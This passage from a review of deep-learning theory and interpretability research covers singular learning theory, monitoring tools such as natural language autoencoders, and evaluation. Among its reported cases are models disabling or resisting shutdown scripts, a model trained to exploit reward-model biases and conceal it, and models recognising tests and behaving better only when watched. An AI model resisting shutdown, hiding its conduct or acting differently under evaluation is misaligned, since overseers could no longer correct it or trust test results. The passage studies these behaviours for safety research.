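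Sceptics also say that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues doubt that AI alone will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and they expect human experts to stay involved. This reply looks weaker after AI's advances in mathematics in 2026. Their stronger argument is that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow themselves, whoever discovers it.

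### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is a rival approach that starts from statistics. It describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns weight to every possible parameter setting and gives more to those that fit the data better. Watanabe's central result concerns which region of the loss surface gets the most weight.

After n training examples, a setting with average loss L has a weight proportional to e^(−nL). Only settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss in their region keep much weight, so the amount of room near the bottom matters as well as the depth. Suppose the loss near the bottom rises as w², where w is the distance from it. Settings within 0.0001 of the lowest loss then lie within 0.01 of the bottom. If the loss rises as w⁴, they lie within 0.1, which is ten times as much room. In general, the room within a small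 margin ε shrinks as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. It is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. For large n, and leaving out smaller terms, the learner favours the region with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

This formula implies that a learner can switch suddenly from one region to another as the number of examples grows. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 5, while region B has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 25. With 10,000 examples, the totals are about 5,046 for A and 5,130 for B, so the learner favours A, the simpler but less accurate region. With 30,000 examples, the totals are about 15,052 for A and 14,958 for B, so it favours B. The switch comes at about 20,000 examples.

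Researchers in developmental interpretability apply this idea to real networks by treating training as a series of such transitions and looking for the internal structure that forms at each one. If that works, the theory would connect the shape of the loss surface to circuits, which the work on sharpness hasn't done. Sharpness also can't properly measure the extra room in the w⁴ valley, because the curvature at the bottom is zero.

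But developers don't train networks this way. Gradient descent follows a single path through the landscape and may never reach the region that a Bayesian learner would favour. For a large network, researchers also have to estimate λ rather than derive it. Simon and colleagues see the approach as a different set of tools for the same goal and expect the two groups to learn from each other.

### From curvature to behaviour

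So far, the laws of training are little help in predicting what evaluators want to know, such as whether a model will write correct code, leak private data or deceive its users. Cohen and Damian acknowledge that their theory shows how the learning rate limits sharpness but not how that limit affects what the network learns. Damian and colleagues report that higher learning rates gave better results on new data in one standard setting, but this correlation with overall accuracy doesn't predict any particular ability.

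The most promising link concerns catastrophic overtraining, in which more pretraining makes a model worse after fine-tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) proposes an explanation based on the edge of stability. Developers lower the learning rate η during pretraining, which raises the threshold 2/η and lets the sharpness climb. Fine-tuning then disturbs the existing features more in a sharper model. The study found rising sharpness in five language models, measured indirectly by how much adding random noise to a model's parameters changes its predictions.

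The law would then link a number the developer chooses to a failure that users would notice. The evidence is incomplete, because the team compared the indirect measure with true sharpness only in a model with 14 million parameters. In an ordinary training run, the learning rate also falls as the model sees more text, so either the lower learning rate or the additional text could be responsible. A developer could separate the two effects by training several copies of a model on the same text with different learning-rate schedules, fine-tuning them in the same way, and measuring which abilities each loses.

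Researchers have had more success forecasting memorisation, which matters because a model can repeat private text from its training data. Biderman and colleagues report that copies of a model saved partway through training are better predictors of what it will finally memorise than smaller, fully trained models are. A developer who predicts a problem this way can change the data before training ends. However, the forecast comes from measuring memorisation directly, and nobody has derived it from curvature or any other part of learning mechanics.

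## Research programmes that set general laws aside

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both shifted their priorities towards narrower questions about particular models. They expect this work to do more good, and sooner, than a search for general laws of neural networks, though neither team has shown that such laws don't exist. Their reason is roughly that a company deciding this month whether to release a model cannot wait for someone to derive the model's behaviour from the curvature of its loss surface.

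### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team had been disappointed by its own results and other people's. One obstacle is that when a researcher disables one component of a network, others take over some of its work, so the experiment doesn't clearly show what the component does. Another, which Google DeepMind describes in a companion post, is that most techniques explain how a model computes a single token. Current models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act, and each token is chosen partly at random and affects the ones after it.

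The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then picks a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem in an existing model, and tries the simplest methods first. It aims to find out within about two weeks whether an open-ended exploration is making progress.

The team learned this lesson from its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It had spent much of 2024 improving them, mostly by making their reconstructions more accurate, without learning whether they were useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting prompts from users who want help doing harm. They expected a detector built from a few readable SAE features to work well on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe, which can use every number in the activation, seemed more likely to rely on accidental patterns.

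The detectors were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE item could not separate even the training prompts. About 20 items together could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the task needed. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model lacks a single concept of harmful intent or has one that the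 SAE failed to find.

The SAE helped in one way, by exposing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on problems like this with simpler methods. Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority, though it still recommends SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for. The reasoning seems sound to me as far as it goes, because the team tested a prediction that could have failed, and it did.

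Sometimes the team doesn't need to look inside the network. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after a warning that it would shut down before finishing a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation that worked for Gemini can't be assumed to apply to other models.

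In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objects that planning for impact steers people away from the deepest science, since Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects that too many will, because they enjoy it.

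The Google DeepMind team's own leading example partly supports the critic. It is an Anthropic experiment that exposed a model's awareness of being tested. Jack Lindsey's team had no proxy task when they began it, but wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards "thinking" it was in real use. Google DeepMind attributes their success to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

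### The case for full understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

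Gao also argues that the field has made measurable progress towards the ambitious goal. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, such as replacing activations with ones predicted from written explanations, so the field has to use weaker measures for now, and its results on those have improved. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 in all. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team gets such small circuits by training new models with few connections, and it has not yet extended the method to existing models.

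A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible, because a model contains more detail than any person can hold. Even fully answering one question would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes the answer. Someone who settles for a strong but incomplete argument is doing something close to pragmatic work. Another commenter points out that pragmatic work has a limit, because developers who use an internal warning signal to correct a model also create pressure towards models that don't trigger the signal. Knowing what causes the problem would let them fix the cause instead.

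Gao's most persuasive argument is the one from generality. The Codex result shows how quickly a local explanation can stop applying, though a full account of one small network isn't necessarily general either. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up from Goodfire to Cammarata's essay, also continues the search for natural units.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

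Anthropic made a similar change a year after Google DeepMind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey was first author of the study that traced Claude's path from Dallas to Austin, which is a good example of that agenda. The team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

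Much of the new work is monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write out less of their reasoning, monitoring it requires inspecting their activations. The rest of the work is closer to forensics. Investigators want to know what led to each incident in which an AI system attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

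The team still does basic science, but on different subjects. It now studies model cognition at several levels of abstraction and how training generalises, partly to predict how a training method will affect a model's alignment. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though they are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

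One of these tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts represented at a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a preliminary improvement that sorts activations into clusters, works out a separate translation for each, and combines the translations with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that translate badly. The improved lens reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, and the procedure does not require a theory of what concepts are.

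### Describing an activation in words

Natural language autoencoders take this approach furthest. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation and h′ the rebuilt one, training minimises

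|h − h′|²

An SAE has the same aim, but has to express an activation as a combination of dictionary items. Here the bottleneck is ordinary language.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because the model has not been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word. The team therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while continuing to train the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

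The team scores each reconstruction by how much it reduces squared error compared with always guessing the average activation. That guess scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage reached 0.3 to 0.4 and the second 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code, and without the first stage some runs degenerated into garbled text. To test for such a code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

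The most useful descriptions gave investigators an idea they would not have thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. This led the team to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

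The team also tested whether the descriptions matter causally. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 seemed to have settled on "rabbit" as its next rhyme before starting the second line. The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, and some of the altered lines were odd. This is decent evidence that the description captured part of a plan, but not all of it.

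In a harder trial, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku misbehaved. Anthropic had trained the model to do so. It first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

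Agents with the new tool could find the root cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs didn't reliably help. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, did well without either tool. The new tool helped agents connect a quirk to its cause but did little to help them find more of the individual quirks.

This success has two caveats. The team had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which is the kind this tool supplies, although two of the researchers checked the grading of 22 reports by hand. The tool also worked when trained on a layer just before the middle of the network, but a version trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through produced no mention of reward models.

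Its best-known fault is that the descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has just read, and further training did not reduce them. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that does not appear in the passage. General themes are more reliable than details, and statements are more reliable when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. The team can only check statements about the text, because there are no known correct answers for statements about what the model believes. The verbaliser is also a language model itself, so it could infer things the activation doesn't contain.

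The tool also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. The descriptions, even when accurate, don't relate one quantity to another. They can suggest what to investigate in one model, but researchers still have to make the comparisons that might lead to a law.

### When a model recognises the test

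The same tool revealed a problem for the search for laws of behaviour. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him. It never suggested in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

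Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases across 16 evaluations. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens and counted the model as aware if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

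Since no one can observe what the model believes, the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they added a direction associated with testing to the activations, and fell when they subtracted that direction. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote prompts to sound more natural, such as by turning an exam question about a chemical into a message from someone in a laboratory.

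The checks support the direction of the measure but not its size. If 1 percent of a transcript's tokens would give a description that mentions a test, a sample of 50 tokens includes at least one of them about 40 percent of the time, and a sample of 200 does so 87 percent of the time. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it was being tested, apparently because 50 tokens cover so little of a long response.

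A model's awareness that it is being tested can change the result. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent. Lindsey's team suspected that the model was recognising the tests. They subtracted a direction for test awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The subtraction itself could have caused some of the bad behaviour if the direction also carried concepts related to misconduct. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but says researchers need to check for it.

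Brahe's observations did not affect the orbit of Mars, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. This can produce a regular but false trend. Suppose three successive models each misbehave in 10 percent of real situations and of tests they do not recognise, but never in tests they recognise. If they recognise 20, 60 and 95 percent of tests, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 8, 4 and 0.5 percent. An evaluator could fit a smooth curve to these figures and forecast near-perfect conduct from the next model, although conduct in real use has not changed. Test recognition could partly explain Fable 5.2's low misalignment score.

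Awareness of being tested affects measures of ability less than measures of conduct, because recognising a test doesn't help a model solve a problem that is beyond it, though the model could still fail on purpose. A law about conduct would have to include awareness as a variable. The current tool can rank situations by awareness but cannot measure how likely the model thinks it is that it is being tested. Until someone can measure that, the safest comparison is between the same model's behaviour with awareness suppressed and with it left alone.

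### Catalogues and the turnover of models

Most of these results concern one model at a time. Model Science, a programme proposed in 2025 and 2026, argues for this kind of deep study of individual models. Modelpedia, a catalogue of findings, appeared in September 2026.

A good catalogue is useful even if it never leads to a law. A developer whose model starts answering in the wrong language could look up the Russian case and check the training data for untranslated replies. Whether the catalogue also helps researchers find laws depends on what it records. Kepler could use Brahe's tables because they recorded the same quantity repeatedly. A collection of striking findings, each from a different method on a different model, would provide little basis for a law.

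The rhyming experiment could be a model for a more useful entry. Anthropic first found this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then found it in Opus 4.6 using the same verse. But replacing the activation outright with the edited version consistently changed Haiku's rhyme and had no effect on Opus's, possibly because the plan is at a different layer in the larger model. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but twenty such comparisons might show how a plan's location depends on a model's size or depth.

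Studying individual models is difficult because they are replaced quickly. The 2025 tracing study examined a model from 2024. The paper on natural language autoencoders came out in May 2026 and mainly studied Opus 4.6; by November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. These dates are consistent with Horvitz and West's 2026 warning that understanding is falling behind. Rapid replacement pushes researchers towards quick answers about the current model, but it also shortens the time those answers remain useful.

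How much this matters depends on how many findings carry over from one generation of models to the next. If 80 percent do, a third still hold after five generations, and an old catalogue is a reasonable guide to a new model. If only half do, just 3 percent still hold after five generations, and researchers have to start almost from scratch. I know of no measurement of this rate. Researchers could measure it by rerunning a fixed set of catalogued experiments on every new model, and AI agents can already do some of this work. The findings that kept holding would be the ones worth trying to turn into laws.
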